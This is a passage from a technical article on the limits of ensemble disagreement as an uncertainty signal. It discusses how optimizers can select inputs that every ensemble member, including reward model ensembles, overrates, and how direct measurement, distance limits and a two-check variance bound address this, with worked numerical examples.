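This problem mostly doesn't affect numerical predictions. If four surrogates correctly predict a yield of 7 and training moves them to 5, 6, 8 and 9, their average is still 7. Abe and colleagues confirmed that ensembles of large regression networks can benefit from a reward for diversity. They also say that their argument may not apply to ensembles that average raw scores instead of probabilities, as reward model ensembles do. But they cite work by Jeffares and colleagues in which training for diversity found degenerate solutions even in regression. For instance, one member could add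 10 to every prediction while another subtracts 10. The members would then disagree equally on every input, so the user couldn't use their disagreement to tell which predictions are less reliable.

Developers can also vary the members without making any of them worse, for example by using different architectures. Abe and colleagues assembled 1,477 mixed ensembles from existing image classifiers. When average member quality was the same, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles with a single architecture. But the best ensembles combined the best classifiers, which made nearly identical predictions. This was also true on corrupted photographs. Developers who choose members for accuracy will therefore tend to get little disagreement among them.

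These results concern the quality of the averaged prediction. An ensemble that is slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs could still give better warnings on severely novel inputs, but Abe and colleagues did not test this. Their finding about correct predictions suggests that such an ensemble would give more false alarms on familiar images. A developer could avoid the loss of accuracy by using one ensemble for predictions and another for warnings, much as Diaz-Bone and colleagues separated the two tasks.

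### Members can differ and still all be wrong

Suppose that a more diverse ensemble predicts 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 for the protein that yields 2.5. The standard deviation is now 1.4, which is a clear warning. But the mean minus the standard deviation is 5.6 and the lowest prediction is 5, so either rule still ranks this design above a familiar one that reliably yields 4. Wide disagreement shows that the members' individual errors are large, but it doesn't measure the error they share.

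Because of the identification limit, no test can detect shared error from the predictions alone. Afrin and Shihab conclude that developers who discard answers on which the judges disagree remove hard cases where the judges' errors differ, but keep answers that all the judges overrate.

They also ran a small pilot that used disagreement to choose which prompts a language model learned from. Over three pairs of training runs, a separate judge scored this model 0.023 higher than one trained on randomly chosen prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot can't show whether the method helps.

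### Measuring what the optimizer selects

Data about the region the optimizer has reached can reveal a shared error there. Young gives an extreme example of why more of the usual data may not reveal it. In it, all training inputs are of one kind, and their labels are coin flips. The label of a second kind of input depends on a hidden bit that has no influence on the training data. A million more training examples would give no information about this bit, but one labeled input of the second kind would reveal it.

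If each of those labels is wrong 10% of the time, the remaining uncertainty after $k$ labels is at most $0.6^k$ in Young's units. Ten labels reduce it from 0.368 to at most 0.006. If the novel kind makes up a small fraction $\eta$ of newly collected data, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. A biochemist who wants to know whether optimized proteins work should therefore measure some of them rather than thousands more familiar ones.

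With $m$ optimized designs, the average overestimate is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\mu(x_i) - y_i\big),$$

where $\mu(x_i)$ is the ensemble's prediction and $y_i$ the measurement. If nine designs are overrated by 4.5 grams per litre on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is only 0.5. Nine measurements then reveal an error that a thousand members would not. The designs should be a random sample of those the optimizer selected. Choosing the ones with the most disagreement would favour individual errors and could miss the shared one.

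The estimate applies only to the search that produced the designs. Once the developer retrains the ensemble on the new measurements, the optimizer may find other inputs that all members overrate, so each round of search needs its own measurements.

An exact verifier, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or an answer key, can check every candidate with little effort. But it can only assess what it tests, and it gives no guidance if every candidate fails. Afrin and Shihab tried using software tests to measure the quality of a small language model's programs, but the model did not pass a single set of tests, so the results could not show which programs were closer to correct.

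### Distance as a separate signal

The distance from a new input to the nearest training examples also provides information that the members' predictions don't contain. Agreement among the members doesn't reduce this distance, and in the carbon experiments it kept growing even where their disagreement levelled off or fell. A designer could set a limit on the distance, accepting only designs within a range where measurements have confirmed the predictions.

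Distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how wrong the prediction will be. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model, in which the value of an input $x$ is $x \cdot \theta$ for unknown weights $\theta$. An input of zero has a value of zero whatever the weights are, so its value is certain even if no such input has ever occurred. An input close to the data can still have a poorly known value if it lies in a direction along which the data barely vary. An agent given a bonus for rare inputs would therefore explore the wrong places.

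The results with random waves have the same weakness, since the spread the waves produce depends on distance and was better at detecting novelty than at ranking errors. The user also has to decide which differences between inputs matter. Two proteins that differ in one amino acid are close by most measures, yet one may work while the other is unstable. In offline design, a strict limit on distance can also exclude the best designs, which often lie outside the data.

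### Two independent checks

When no exact verifier exists, developers often compare an ensemble with another imperfect judge, whose own noise then looks like shared error. Afrin and Shihab propose using two such checks. Let $Y$ be the error of the ensemble's score for an answer, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ the errors of the checks. Subtracting each check's score from the ensemble's gives $Y - \eta_1$ and $Y - \eta_2$, and

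$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y - \eta_1,\, Y - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,\eta_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,\eta_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2).$$

If the three errors are unrelated, only $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ remains, which limits how far a search can inflate the score. In simulations with unrelated errors, the method's estimate was within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625 at every noise level.

The assumption is demanding. Suppose one check makes exactly the same errors as the ensemble, so that $\eta_2 = Y$. Then $Y - \eta_2$ is zero for every answer, so the estimated variance is also zero and the ensemble looks safe, even if the other check is perfect.

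Afrin and Shihab applied the method to school mathematics problems, with the answer key as one check and a reward model outside the ensemble as the other. They used two answers to each of 80 problems. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but a guarantee also requires a margin for chance. With scores between 0 and 1 and a 2.5% risk of error, this margin was

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/0.025)}{2 \times 80}} \approx 0.61,$$

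about 36 times the estimate. In all 855 combinations of judges, scoring rule and number of candidates, the guarantee said only that the error was no larger than the scale allows. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

Even that would not make this guarantee useful. Its upper bound on the selected answer's error also contains the term $\tfrac{2}{3}\log(K/0.025)$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. For 32 candidates this term is 4.8, but the error can't exceed 2. A tighter version that Afrin and Shihab calculated would still reach the maximum with a variance of 0.017.

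They could have learned more from the answer key alone. Checking the selected answers to 80 problems against it would give the average overestimate to within about 0.2, because the standard error can't be much above $1/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.11$. That average would describe only one particular search and wouldn't guarantee anything about a single answer, but it would need no assumption about a second check.
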